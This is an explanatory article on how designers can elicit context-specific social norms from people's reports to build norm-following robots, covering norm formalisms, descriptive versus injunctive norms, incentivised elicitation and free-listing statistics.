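# How robots can learn the social norms of particular settings from what people report

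## What is a context-specific norm, and why ask people about it?

A mobile phone rings in a library. Its owner answers, whispers "hold on", walks outside, and takes the call in a normal voice. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) opens with this case and lists three rules that the situation seems to have brought to the owner's mind: one should answer when somebody calls, one must not talk on the phone in a library, and one may whisper there briefly. Outside, the ban on talking no longer applies, so the owner no longer needs permission to whisper.

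Rules of this kind are social norms, and a robot that works among people will need to know many of them. A robot that delivers medicine in a hospital, for example, has to knock at some doors and speak quietly inside. In one line of research, much of it from Brown University and Tufts University in the United States, researchers show people a picture of a setting, ask them to name or judge the actions that belong there, and train an algorithm on the answers. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, funded part of the work. In DARPA's *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017), the programme manager Reza Ghanadan said the task is hard because there seem to be an enormous number of norms, they are highly context-specific, and any one situation activates only the relevant few.

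### The parts of a norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, on two conditions. Enough members of the community must follow the instruction, and enough of them must demand of each other that they follow it. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, keep both conditions and write a norm as a list of five items:

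N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

In a ban on phone calls, S is the community, say the people who use one university library. C is the context, being a reader in that library. A is the action, talking on the phone. D is the deontic operator (a term from the logic of duties), which shows whether the community requires the action or forbids it, and its subscript f gives the strength of the demand. P is prevalence, the extent to which the community actually obeys.

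Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, expect "enough" people to mean a majority in most cases, though the threshold may vary with the type of norm and the community. The definition does not require punishment, so a community can have a norm that it has never had to enforce. For Malle and colleagues (2019), an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that the community follows and demands the behaviour, and tries to follow the instruction for that reason. A delivery robot that is quiet in the library only because it has no loudspeaker is therefore not complying with a norm.

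A single number can represent both D and f. Malle and colleagues (2020) describe a scale on which −1 is the strongest prohibition, 0 is permission and +1 is the strongest prescription. The 2019 version runs from 0 to 1, with permission at 0.5. English has words for many of the steps in between, such as "frown upon" and "forbid" for prohibitions, and "suggest" and "require" for prescriptions.

Malle and colleagues (2019) distinguish a norm's strength, or how strongly a community demands compliance, from its prevalence, or how many people comply. The two usually go together, but not always. When a community's norms are changing, a strong demand sometimes persists after obedience has begun to decline. Nearly everyone may also follow a weakly demanded norm if complying brings benefits of its own. A robot that inferred a norm's strength only from how many people obey it would be wrong in both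 cases.

### Three types of norm

The three rules in the library case are a prescription (one should answer a call), a prohibition (one must not talk on the phone) and a permission (one may whisper). Sarathy's team asked different participants about each type. The question was "Are you supposed to do this here?" for prescriptions, "Are you forbidden to do this here?" for prohibitions, and "Are you allowed to do this here?" for permissions.

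The types of norm also affect an agent's planning differently. A prescription gives the agent a goal. A prohibition makes it drop a goal if pursuing that goal would involve a forbidden action or outcome, and a permission confirms that a goal it already has is acceptable. Prescriptions and prohibitions are therefore less alike than the symmetrical scale suggests. A robot can work out what to do next from a single prescription, but it could have any number of prohibitions and still not know what to do, because each one only removes an option.

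Permissions fit the definition awkwardly, because a community can hardly demand that its members follow an instruction that leaves them free to do as they like. The scale therefore puts permission at zero, where there is no demand in either direction. But zero is also the natural place for an action the community has no view on. Malle and colleagues (2020) avoid this confusion in their design by giving such actions no value and treating them as irrelevant to the context.

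### Context includes a role

According to Malle and colleagues (2019), a context includes the place, the time of day, the kind of event, the other people present and their roles, and the agent's own role. The experiments simplify this to a pictured scene in which a person has a particular role, such as a waitress in a restaurant.

Norms depend a great deal on a person's role. In the same restaurant, a customer should sit down and stay out of the kitchen, while a waiter should remain standing and go into it. A learning algorithm that ignored roles would watch pupils and their teacher in a classroom and wrongly infer that the teacher was violating norms. Designers therefore have to decide what job a robot will do, and among whom, before anyone can say which norms it needs. In its guidance *Ethically Aligned Design*, the engineers' association IEEE likewise says that self-driving cars and care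 robots may need very different norms, even within one community.

A single place can contain several contexts. In an example from Malle and colleagues (2020), a robot working as a nurse's assistant should generally be quiet in a patient's room, but it should answer if the patient asks a question and announce itself if it is bringing medication. These instructions seem contradictory if the patient's room is treated as one context.

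### Norms, preferences and values

Standing in line to order coffee is a norm, because people both do it and expect it of each other. Putting milk in the coffee is a widespread preference. In terms of the five items, it has a high P because many people do it, but they don't demand it of anyone else.

A norm names an action and the context in which to perform it, whereas a value such as loyalty or honesty is an ideal that people can live up to through many different actions in many different settings. A person can be loyal to a friend by keeping a secret, for example, or by telling her something she would rather not hear. IEEE finds it difficult to envision a computational structure that corresponds directly to "fairness" or "autonomy", and considers it more realistic to build explicit norms into a machine. Since a community's norms probably reflect its values, a machine built with those norms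 would reflect those values too. Norms still need more detail before a machine can use them. A robot cannot apply "do not stand too close to people", for instance, until somebody specifies a distance.

### Why designers ask

Somebody has to find out what the social norms are, because they are not published as laws are. People express them through behaviour, language and custom, but signs that state them are rare, and people may put them into words even less often. Norms also differ between communities, from families to whole nations, which is why IEEE considers a universal set of norms for all machines in all contexts unrealistic. They vary somewhat even within one nursing home, and they change over time, as they did when people began to carry phones into public places.

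Language models have absorbed many customs from text, so consulting one may well be good enough for customs that most people share. It is less promising where a community has habits of its own. *NormGym* (2026), a test of how well artificial agents pick up unfamiliar conventions, uses 50 arbitrary norms so that an agent cannot rely on prior knowledge and must learn them from the people around it. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for robots in the home, addresses a related problem. A model that behaves well under familiar household rules may have taken the rules into account, or it may just have done what is customary in most homes. To distinguish the two, *LUDIUS* reverses the relevant rules in 11 episodes and checks whether models that passed under the original rules can also pass under the reversed ones.

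A robot could also learn norms by watching people, but Malle and colleagues (2019) doubt that this is sufficient. They accept that observation is a powerful source of evidence, and that children infer norms from other people's behaviour from the age of two or three. But when people comply with a prohibition, there is typically nothing to see. A room full of silent readers looks the same whether the library bans phone calls or nobody happens to be making one. The behaviour that a robot can see may not be guided by a norm either. On a warm day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is norm-guided. Two clues to the difference are that people queue in a very uniform way and that each of them would rather have been served at once. To use the second clue, however, a machine must work out what people would have preferred to do, which no algorithm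 could do in 2019.

Disapproval would settle many of these cases, but only after somebody breaks the norm. If people in a queue scold someone for pushing in, an onlooker immediately learns that pushing in is prohibited. But scolding is rarest in well-behaved communities, which are where one would want to train a robot. Praise is little help in learning prescriptions, since hardly anyone is praised for standing in line. A hospital also would not want a robot to learn by trying things out on patients and waiting for complaints.

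I think the case against watching is somewhat overstated where prohibitions are concerned.

 

People can infer a ban from behaviour alone if they assume that norms apply to everyone while preferences vary. When a dozen strangers on different errands all walk round a lawn, a rule explains it better than separate preferences do. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) reports an experiment in which laypeople reasoned much like this. A statistical model built on the same assumption predicted their conclusions very well, for both prohibitions and obligations. However, participants started with strong expectations, which made it hard to detect whether seeing people comply strengthened their belief in a norm.

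Simulated agents can do something similar. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a newcomer watched experienced agents and learned most of their norms within 300 time steps, where earlier methods had needed millions. But it also inferred many norms that did not exist. If the others had never done something, the newcomer was liable to conclude that it was forbidden, when they had just had no occasion to do it. The absence of a behaviour is therefore some evidence of a prohibition, but often too little to tell a rule from a coincidence. Asking "Are you forbidden to do this here?" is a direct way to tell them apart.

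### What answers leave out

Asking people about norms can miss how they actually behave. Sarathy's team imagine a person who enters a library for the first time and sees someone eating in an armchair despite a sign that says no food or drink. If surveyed, the readers there would probably mention the rule on the sign, but they would be much less likely to mention the eating.

This matters for P, the last of the five items, because P stands for actual obedience and a questionnaire can only collect reports and beliefs about it. The early papers blur this distinction by also using "prevalence" for the share of respondents who name a norm or accept it as applicable. That share measures agreement about the rule. Everyone in a library could agree that nobody may eat there, even if many of them do.

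Honest respondents can be mistaken as well. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil allow for an "illusory norm", which a person sincerely holds although the community neither follows it nor expects anyone to. What people commonly do (the descriptive norm) can also differ from what they approve of (the injunctive norm), so it matters a good deal which one a question is about. Malle and colleagues (2019) would have the designer supply a starting value for prevalence, which the robot would then revise both by watching the community and by asking its members, much as travellers abroad ask the locals.

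### From answers to a robot

The 2020 Brown University proposal turns this mixture of asking and correcting into four stages. First, designers settle the community and the robot's role and identify the norms that apply. They use surveys but also, for a nurse's assistant, training materials, hospital manuals and interviews, and they expect the resulting starting norm base to be incomplete. Second, they implement these norms in a program without a body, which plans actions for the tasks it receives. Third, members of the community evaluate the plans in a teaching game, where a mistake harms nobody. The fourth stage repeats the second and third while adding abilities such as scene recognition, and the physical robot goes to work only once it has proved reliable and users trust it. Malle and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that the model had not yet been fully tested. Much depends on matters the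 outline leaves open: how to word the questions, how many people must answer them, how an algorithm should treat conflicting answers, how the robot can tell which context it is in, and whether people want a robot to follow their own norms at all.

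## Should people be asked what others do or what they approve of?

If a researcher asks a nurse whether it is normal on her ward to wash your hands before touching a patient, the nurse could honestly say yes, because the hospital requires it, or no, because half her colleagues skip it when they are busy. A robot trained on a mixture of such answers would learn neither what people on the ward do nor what they expect of one another.

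Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated descriptive norms, or what most people do, from injunctive norms, or what most people approve of, because the two influence people for different reasons. What most people do is evidence of what works, so copying them is usually a safe shortcut. People follow injunctive norms to gain approval or avoid disapproval. The two kinds of norm are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of, so the psychologists studied littering, which many people do even though most condemn it.

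### An experiment with litter

The subjects were 139 hospital visitors walking back to their cars in a parking garage. The experimenters cleaned the garage floor for some of them and covered it with handbills, sweet wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups for others. Each driver found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby, and a hidden observer noted whether the driver dropped it on the floor. In the littered garage 41% of drivers dropped it, compared with 11% in the clean one.

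The experimenters also had half the drivers pass a young accomplice who dropped a handbill on the floor, and the other half pass one who was just walking by. In the littered garage, 54% of drivers littered after seeing the accomplice drop the handbill, and 32% did otherwise. In the clean garage, the figures were 6% and 14%. Cialdini's team argue that the falling paper drew people's attention to the floor, where they saw what everybody else had done. If the drivers had merely imitated the accomplice, they should have littered more in the clean garage too.

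The fall from 14% to 6% is too small to be statistically reliable by itself, although the overall pattern is reliable. In a second experiment, with 358 visitors to an amusement park, 18% of those on a clean path dropped a handbill, compared with 10% of those on a path with a single handbill lying on it. This difference was not significant either. The share rose to about 40% on the most littered paths.

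The main effect is much more secure, and it matters more for robots. The experimenters switched the garage between clean and littered every two hours. Visitors' opinion of littering is very unlikely to have changed that often, yet they littered almost four times as much when the garage was already littered. A robot that learned by watching the garage only during a littered period would have concluded that littering was acceptable there.

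### Three questions about washing hands

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes three kinds of belief, which Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Experimental methods*, a review of how economists measure norms. A personal normative belief is a person's own view of what people should do. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what others think one should do. In Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they believe enough others follow it and enough others expect them to, perhaps with a penalty if they don't. A nurse who would wash her hands whatever her colleagues did or thought is acting on her own conviction, so a ward full of such nurses could all behave alike without having a social norm in this sense.

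Suppose a hospital asks 100 staff on a ward one question of each kind. The answers below are invented to show how much responses to the two questions could differ.

| Kind of belief | Question | Invented answers | What a robot could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal belief | Do you think that staff here should wash their hands before every contact with a patient? | 95 say yes | Staff consider washing right |
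| Expectation of what others do | Out of 100 colleagues here, how many wash their hands before every contact with a patient? | The typical guess is 50 | A nurse walking up to a bed may have unwashed hands |
| Expectation of what others demand | Out of 100 colleagues here, how many think that you should wash your hands before every contact with a patient? | The typical guess is 60 | Staff are unsure that colleagues would back them if they objected to unwashed hands |

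A robot that hands out dressings could use the second answer by offering hand gel first. But if it treated that answer as an instruction, it would disinfect its own gripper only about half the time. The third answer would help a designer decide how the robot should remind people. If nurses think that many of their colleagues don't mind, they may find a spoken reminder in front of a patient officious, and a light on the gel dispenser might be better. Somebody would have to observe the nurses on the ward to find out how often they really wash their hands.

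Bicchieri and Erte Xiao introduced a way of collecting two of these beliefs together. They used the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. They asked participants whether the first player should split the money about equally, then asked them to guess how many others had said yes and paid them if they guessed right. Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether people know what the others think.

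### Paying people to give the common answer

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, instead gave respondents a description of a situation and a list of the possible actions. In the practice example, somebody finds a wallet in a coffee shop and can take it, ask the people nearby whether it is theirs, leave it alone or give it to the manager. Respondents rated each action as very or somewhat socially inappropriate, or somewhat or very socially appropriate. At the end, the experimenters drew one action at random and paid a bonus of $5 in Pittsburgh or $10 in Michigan to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session. The experimenters converted the four ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and averaged them for each action.

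The payment gives respondents a reason to set their own opinion aside. A man who sees nothing wrong with keeping a lost wallet, but knows that most people condemn it, earns the bonus by condemning it. The respondents cannot talk to each other, and any rating would pay the same if everyone chose it, so they need a rating that stands out to all of them. Krupka and Weber assume that a shared norm makes one stand out. They left out a neutral option because it might have stood out for reasons unrelated to any norm.

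The method showed that respondents judged the same outcome differently depending on the action that led to it. In one version of the dictator game, the first player starts with $10 and can give some to the other player. In the other version, both players start with $5, and the first can give money to the other player or take it from them. The possible final amounts are the same in both versions, but the 199 respondents, who each rated one version, judged taking more harshly than failing to give. Ending up with $8 against the other player's $2 scored −0.44 when the first player gave $2 and −0.67 when they took $3.

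To predict behaviour from such scores, Krupka and Weber assume that people weigh money against approval:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the money that action a brings, V is the value a person places on that money, N(a) is the average rating of the action, and γ is how much the person cares about the rating. Suppose that V is the number of dollars and γ is 2.9. In the giving version, keeping all $10 has a rating of −0.80 and is worth 10 − 2.9 × 0.80 = 7.68. An equal split has a rating of 0.87 and is worth 5 + 2.9 × 0.87 = 7.52, so this person keeps everything. In the taking version, the ratings are −0.90 and 0.93. Taking everything is now worth 7.39 and the equal split 7.70, so the same person shares. When other students played the two versions for real money, more of them chose the equal split in the taking version than in the giving version.

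Ratings of what is appropriate can therefore help to predict what people will do, although they don't measure behaviour itself. The equation also treats behaviour as a compromise between the norm and people's own gain, so a robot that copied people would also copy their pursuit of gain, which is of no use to it.

### Does the payment matter?

Most tests find that paying people for matching answers has little effect, which is helpful because paying hundreds of nurses this way would be inconvenient. Veselý (2015), in *Elicitation of normative and fairness judgments*, got virtually the same ratings with and without payment. König-Kersting (2025), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, ran two experiments with more than 1,200 participants, varying how prominently the instructions mentioned the paid matching, and found no change in the pattern of answers.

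*Incentivizing social norm elicitation* (Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo, 2026) reports the largest set of tests, with 5,114 participants. In the first of its three studies, people rated how appropriate it was for a doctor to ignore a beggar, a company to raise the price of a drug, and a student to walk off with a lost wallet. Some could earn £1 for each rating that matched other people's. The researchers added a remark to the beggar story that people consider ignoring beggars very appropriate, to test whether paid respondents would converge on that answer, but they did not. Payment noticeably changed only the drug story's average rating, from −0.79 to −0.87. The researchers had feared that thinking about money would make people more lenient towards profit-seeking, but the ratings became harsher.

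Payment did help when respondents had something to gain from their answer. In the second study, people copied out strings of characters and learned whether they had done better or worse than somebody else. They then rated how appropriate it would be to give a bonus to the better performer. Without payment for matching, the average rating was 0.63 among those who stood to lose the bonus and 0.71 among those who stood to win it. With payment, both groups averaged 0.67. However, the bias was small and appeared only in the later 1,020 unpaid respondents, not in the first 484. The paid group also came from a later round of recruitment, so respondents were not randomly assigned to be paid or unpaid.

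In these experiments the unpaid respondents also had to predict the most common rating. The results therefore show that payment adds little once the question is about other people's answers, but not that people give the same answer when asked for their own opinion. For a ward survey, it makes sense to word the question carefully and save the money, except where staff have a stake in the result. Nurses have an obvious stake, for example, in whether a robot may report a nurse who hasn't washed her hands.

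A bigger difficulty is that many people misunderstand the task. In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) asked 751 Americans a comprehension question before they rated the two dictator games. Almost half of those doing the Krupka-Weber task got it wrong at first, compared with fewer than a tenth of those who simply rated how socially appropriate each action was, without having to match other people's ratings. The simple ratings also showed about twice as large a gap between taking and not giving as the paid matching task did, and they fitted the behaviour in the original experiment slightly better than any other method.

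A method that shrinks the difference between two situations is a poor way for robots to learn norms that depend on the situation. Huffman and colleagues suggest that people who have to guess what others will guess fall back on whatever is easiest to agree on, such as the final amounts of money. They caution against relying on the simple ratings where norms are controversial, because people's own opinions may then influence their answers. Even for those ratings, the instructions defined "socially appropriate" as what most people agree is correct or ethical, so the question was not purely about personal opinion.

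The question also needs to make clear who "most people" are. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) obtained similar ratings from dictators, recipients and bystanders, so a respondent's role may not matter much, but group membership can. According to Charness and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans draw on their own party's norms in the matching task only when the experimenter reminds them of their affiliation. Respondents asked about "most people" could therefore answer for Americans in general when the designer wanted to know about the ward.

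The four-point scale causes a different problem because it has no neutral option. If nobody on the ward cares which chair a visitor takes, respondents still have to call each choice appropriate or inappropriate, and a robot could learn a norm that doesn't exist. Charness's team cite an experiment in which people who had a neutral option seemed to use it to express real neutrality. There is a good case for putting the neutral option back in a survey for robots.

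### When common behaviour looks right

Even a carefully worded question about approval may get an answer that is partly about behaviour. In *Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms*, Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that people strongly associate "common" with "moral". They used the implicit association test, a timed sorting task in which people respond faster when two ideas are linked in their minds. In further experiments, participants inferred what people ought to do from what they commonly do, and vice versa. When recalling information about norms, they tended to confuse what is common with what is approved of.

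In six studies with 2,671 participants, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024, *People update their injunctive norm and moral beliefs after receiving descriptive norm information*) found that learning how common a behaviour is can change what people think others approve of, and even their own moral judgement. The behaviours were real ones that participants probably already had opinions about. The studies recorded what people said they intended to do, so they don't show whether anyone acted differently.

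It is often reasonable to infer what people approve of from what they commonly do. People generally try to avoid disapproval, as Eriksson and Strimling (2015) point out, so if many people do something openly, others probably tolerate it. The strength of the inference depends on why people seem to be doing it, and a robot's camera would not record their motives. Eom and Choy, in *Is common behavior considered moral?*, found that people infer a stronger injunctive norm from widespread saving of water or energy when they believe that others do it for the common good rather than for themselves.

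Researchers can make the same mistake. *When are norms prescriptive* (2024), an article on research into ethics in organisations, criticises researchers who describe common behaviour in moral terms and so confuse what people do with what they ought to do. A designer who takes a 50% rate of hand-washing to mean that washing is optional makes this mistake. Asking some respondents about behaviour and others about approval should limit the confusion. If the same people have to answer both questions, it seems wise to ask about approval first, before they have thought about how often their colleagues fall short.

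### When the majority misjudges itself

On the invented ward, 95 of 100 people think staff should wash their hands, but they typically guess that only 60 of their colleagues agree. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others don't share it, or greatly underestimate how many do. Inferring what is right from what is common could easily produce this mistake. Each nurse sees colleagues skip the sink during a rush and concludes that they don't much care. She sometimes skips it herself, and her colleagues conclude the same about her.

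The Krupka-Weber method cannot detect when people are wrong about each other's opinions. It pays a bonus for matching other people's guesses, so if everybody on the ward believes that everybody else finds skipping somewhat appropriate, they can all earn the bonus by answering "somewhat appropriate" while privately disagreeing. Bicchieri and Xiao's two questions would expose the mistake, because researchers could compare people's guesses about others' opinions with the opinions themselves.

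Their method has a weakness of its own, because nobody can pay people for answering the first question, about their own views, truthfully. Nurses may well say they believe in washing their hands because that is the respectable answer. Charness's team cite one test in which this bias was relatively small and not statistically significant, but they consider it a threat where people have reasons to misreport, such as fear of retaliation. Staff would have such a reason if a ward manager handed out and collected the survey in person.

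### Which question for which purpose

A robot built on the five-item formula from Malle and colleagues could store both kinds of norm, but answers to questions such as "Are you supposed to do this here?" provide only the demand. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) checked that such questions don't merely bring out wishes. They asked some participants what they would want to do in a pictured setting, and their lists overlapped with the lists of prescribed actions but were clearly different. "Supposed to" still doesn't specify where the demand comes from. One respondent may be thinking of a posted rule, and another of what colleagues expect or of her own conscience. Where these might differ, the survey has to specify which source to consider. It also needs a separate question about prevalence.

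To predict what people will do, a robot should start with counts of what they usually do in that setting or, if nobody has counted, with what they believe others do. Beliefs about what others approve of also help, since people in the dictator game give up money for approval. If people are wrong about what their colleagues approve of, their mistaken belief will probably predict their behaviour better than the colleagues' real opinions, because people act on what they believe.

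To choose its own action, the robot should mostly go by what people approve of. It is best to ask respondents what members of the named community think one should do, and to use their own views as a check. When the two disagree, as on the invented ward, there is a good case for following the personal views. A robot that acted on the staff's low opinion of each other would leave its hands unwashed, which could reinforce that opinion.

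This advice is hard to reconcile with the definition of a norm as something that enough people both demand and follow. If most staff don't wash their hands, hand-washing fails the second condition, and a robot that applied the definition strictly would drop it from its list. Hospitals have reasons for hand-washing that don't depend on how many people comply, so in this case the designer should enter the rule directly and use the survey only to predict who will break it.

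For some behaviour, though, the reason to do it is that others do. If people in a corridor keep to the right, a delivery robot should too, even if nobody would think worse of someone for walking on the left. Counting the passers-by on each side for an hour would be a better way to find out which side people keep to than a questionnaire.

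## How can people be brought to list the norms of a setting?

Someone writing a survey about a hospital ward has to think of hand-washing before they can ask whether staff should do it. Krupka and Weber could list every possible action because a dictator game allows only a handful. A hospital ward allows thousands, and a robot designer who has never worked on one will not know which of them matter, so it makes sense to have the staff name those that do before writing the survey.

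Anthropologists have long used a technique called free listing to study other subjects. An interviewer names a category, and people list everything they can think of that belongs in it. *AnthroTools*, a guide to software for analysing the answers (Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane, 2017), mentions lists of animals, of plants that treat intestinal worms, and of things that gods like and dislike. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* (Keddem, Barg and Frasso, 2021) dates the technique to the early 1980s, but it seems older, since *AnthroTools* cites work by Romney and D'Andrade from 1964.

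Researchers have to make some assumptions to learn from such lists. *More Similar than Different*, a study of how Latino immigrants in Florida think about depression, states them: people mention familiar items first, people who know more about a subject list more items, and the items most people list are prominent in their community.

The psychologists Tversky and Hemenway came close to collecting norms in *Categories of Environmental Scenes* (1983), a study of how people sort places into kinds. They asked people to list activities that were "appropriate" in various scenes, and the answers were systematic. Tversky and Hemenway treated the answers as evidence about categories, whereas Malle and colleagues (2021) believe they also reveal norms. That may be right, but "appropriate" can also mean only that a place is good for an activity. Swimming is appropriate at a beach in this sense, but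 nobody will criticize you for not swimming.

### The norm generation task

Malle and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into an experiment in which they asked people about norms directly. They started with 40 familiar settings and kept only the public ones, where people are most likely to share norms. From these they chose eight: a library, a boardroom, a beach, a cave, a restaurant, a public restroom, a jogging path and a vegetable harvest. They recruited 121 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of 119 after removing two duplicate accounts.

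Each participant saw four of the scenes in random order. A sentence first gave them a role, such as "You are a farm worker doing this:", and two seconds later a photograph appeared with a question underneath. One group answered "What are you supposed to do here?" for all four scenes, another answered "What are you allowed to do here?", and the rest answered "What are you not allowed to do here?" Everyone had up to 60 seconds per scene to type as many answers as they could, pressing Enter after each.

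People word the same norm in different ways, so two coders grouped answers with very similar meanings. For example, they counted "be quiet", "be silent" and "don't talk" as one norm, but kept "serve customers" separate from "deliver food". The coders agreed more than 80% of the time. The researchers could then calculate respondents' agreement on a norm, which is the percentage who named it for a given scene.

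### What people listed

Participants listed 6.11 norms per scene on average. They typed two thirds of their answers in the first 30 seconds, and the vast majority stopped before the minute ended. The results depended heavily on the question.

| Type of norm | Average number listed | Average agreement on the ten most common | Share of the ten most common found in one scene only |
|---|---|---|---|
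| Prescriptions | 6.37 | 37% | 87.5% |
| Permissions | 7.03 | 38% | 82.5% |
| Prohibitions | 4.95 | 27% | 48.8% |

Prohibitions came last on every measure. They did not take longer to type, and the gap in numbers remained when the researchers controlled for answer length.

Agreement was high for only a few norms per scene. In results from the same task (Malle and colleagues, 2020), an average of 77% of respondents named the most common prescription, but agreement then fell quickly. Only about 15% of respondents listed the tenth most common prohibition, or three of the roughly 20 people who answered each question about each scene.

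To measure context specificity, the researchers checked whether each scene's ten most common prescriptions also appeared in the top ten of any other scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 did not. However, a norm can miss the top ten for a restaurant and still apply there. In the norm recognition task, where people judge actions the experimenter names, participants accepted about half of the prescriptions that came from other scenes. The eight scenes, which included a cave and a boardroom, were also very different from one another. Eight kinds of restaurant would probably have shared many more norms.

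Prohibitions come to mind less easily than prescriptions, even though bad things generally make a stronger impression than good ones. Malle and colleagues (2021) suggest that a few prescriptions are enough to guide a person entering a setting, whereas recalling every prohibition would be wasteful, because most of them forbid things the person was never going to do. For example, some beaches need a rule against nudity because others allow it, but no beach needs a rule against murder. On this account, a prohibition comes to mind only when somebody considers the forbidden action. The researchers add that dangerous places might bring more prohibitions to mind. Their eight scenes included few dangers, so the gap could well be smaller in a hospital, which has many.

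### Two scenes in detail

Sarathy and colleagues printed the most common answers for two of the scenes. These are permissions, given in answer to the question about what is allowed. Position is an answer's average place on the lists that included it.

| Library | Agreement | Position | Jogging path | Agreement | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 84% | 2.1 | Walking | 87% | 1.4 |
| Studying | 68% | 1.8 | Running | 87% | 1.9 |
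| Sitting | 47% | 3.1 | Jogging | 53% | 4.8 |
| Checking out books | 47% | 4.4 | Talking | 53% | 5.1 |
| Using computers | 32% | 5.3 | Listening to music | 33% | 4.3 |
| Learning | 32% | 6.0 | Biking | 27% | 4.7 |
| Being quiet | 32% | 7.5 | Looking at birds | 27% | 6.2 |

The two columns share no actions. Of the 56 most common permitted actions across all eight scenes, only 5 appeared in more than one scene.

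Being quiet appears on the list of permissions for libraries, although libraries require it. The answer is correct, because a community must permit whatever it prescribes, but a robot that learned from this list alone would treat silence as optional. Lists of permissions also cannot replace lists of prescriptions because they omit too many of them. In the 2021 analysis, half of the five most common prescriptions for each scene were missing from the permissions for the same scene.

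The samples also appear to be small. The library percentages are all consistent with a group of 19 respondents and the jogging percentages with a group of 15, so one person's answer changes a score by about five percentage points for the library and seven for jogging.

### One experiment or three?

The 2017, 2020 and 2021 papers seem to describe largely the same answers, although they report different numbers of participants (100, 80 and 119). All three use the same eight scenes and give each person four of them, with 60 seconds per scene. The 2020 paper leaves out permissions, and removing one of three equal groups from 119 people leaves about 80. It also reports the same 70 out of 80 prescriptions as unique to one scene. Its figure for unique prohibitions is slightly lower, 46% instead of 48.8%, but regrouping a few answers could explain the difference. The 100 people in the 2017 paper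 may be an earlier count of the same sample, especially since the 2017 and 2021 papers both go on to describe a recognition experiment with 360 recruits.

Citing the papers as three studies with matching results would therefore probably mean counting the same people several times. However, Malle and colleagues (2021) also ran a second experiment, repeating the task with 120 people per type of norm and 30 seconds per scene. People again listed fewer prohibitions, agreed on them less, and gave ones that were less specific to the context. The paper reports this replication only in a short summary, without the figures.

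Some evidence from outside the study of norms suggests that free lists are repeatable. In *Free Listing Is a Reliable Method for Elucidating the Conceptual Structure*, Wagner compared five sets of lists about music, two of them from the same people, and found that the most important terms appeared in all five.

### Does the wording matter?

The replication also addressed a possible problem with the wording of the original questions. "Not allowed" contains a negation, which people may take longer to process, and this alone could have shortened the lists of prohibitions. When the researchers asked what was "forbidden" instead, the lists of prohibitions were still shorter. For prescriptions they tried "should", "obligated" and "required", and the pattern of results was consistent across all three.

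Besides the people who listed what they would want to do, the replication included a group who listed what came to mind. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions had the same content as any of the ten most common associations, so people asked about norms were evidently doing more than describing the picture.

People may also have misunderstood the question in a way these checks do not exclude, by listing what a place is for. Malle and colleagues (2020) give putting on sunscreen as an example of a participant's answer. It is sensible at a beach, but few bathers demand it of each other, so it hardly meets the researchers' own definition of a norm. Asking what is "required" should discourage such answers more than asking what people are "supposed to" do. According to the summary of the replication, the patterns were alike, but people may still have listed different actions.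 Until somebody compares the lists item by item, a designer who wants only what the community demands would do better to ask what is required.

*The Freelisting Method* (2017) warns that people given a broad prompt tend to work through one subcategory after another and forget common items. "What are you supposed to do when you enter the room of a sleeping patient?" would therefore be a better question than "What are you supposed to do in a hospital?" Keddem and colleagues suggest a warm-up question, such as naming all the animals one can think of, because people are not used to answering in lists. They regard very short lists as a sign that the question is badly conceived. Follow-up questions also help make lists more complete, according to *free list interviewing*, a chapter for teachers of research methods.

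### Counting how early people mention something

Agreement ignores the order of the answers. The usual statistic for free lists, Smith's salience index, takes it into account:

S = (1/N) × Σ (L − R + 1)/L

N is the number of people asked, L is the length of a person's list, and R is the position of the item on that list. The sum runs over everyone who mentioned the item, so anyone who did not adds zero.

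Suppose three nurses list norms for entering a patient's room. The first puts knocking first on a list of four, which scores (4 − 1 + 1)/4 = 1. The second puts it third of four, which scores (4 − 3 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The third doesn't mention it, which scores 0. The scores total 1.5, and dividing by the number of nurses gives S = 0.5. Simple agreement would be two thirds, because two of the three nurses listed knocking.

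Some health papers, including one by Keddem and colleagues and *Perceptions of research participation among underrepresented groups*, print the formula without the "+ 1". The same three lists would then give 0.33. Without the "+ 1", the last item on a list scores zero, so a nurse who wrote only "knock" would count as if she had written nothing. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the researchers calculated them in the same way.

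Merging different wordings can also inflate a norm's score. If a nurse writes "be quiet" first and "don't talk" third on a list of four, and the coders treat the two as one norm, she contributes 1.5 for that norm, although the maximum is supposed to be 1. The software by Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane can be set to count only the first mention, and *Parental perspectives on children's social learning in four cultures* used this setting.

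The index is also only an estimate, because it depends on who took part. *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores* (Major-Smith and Purzycki, 2025) recommends reporting a range. One way to get the range is to draw many new samples at random from the respondents, calculate S in each, and see how much S varies.

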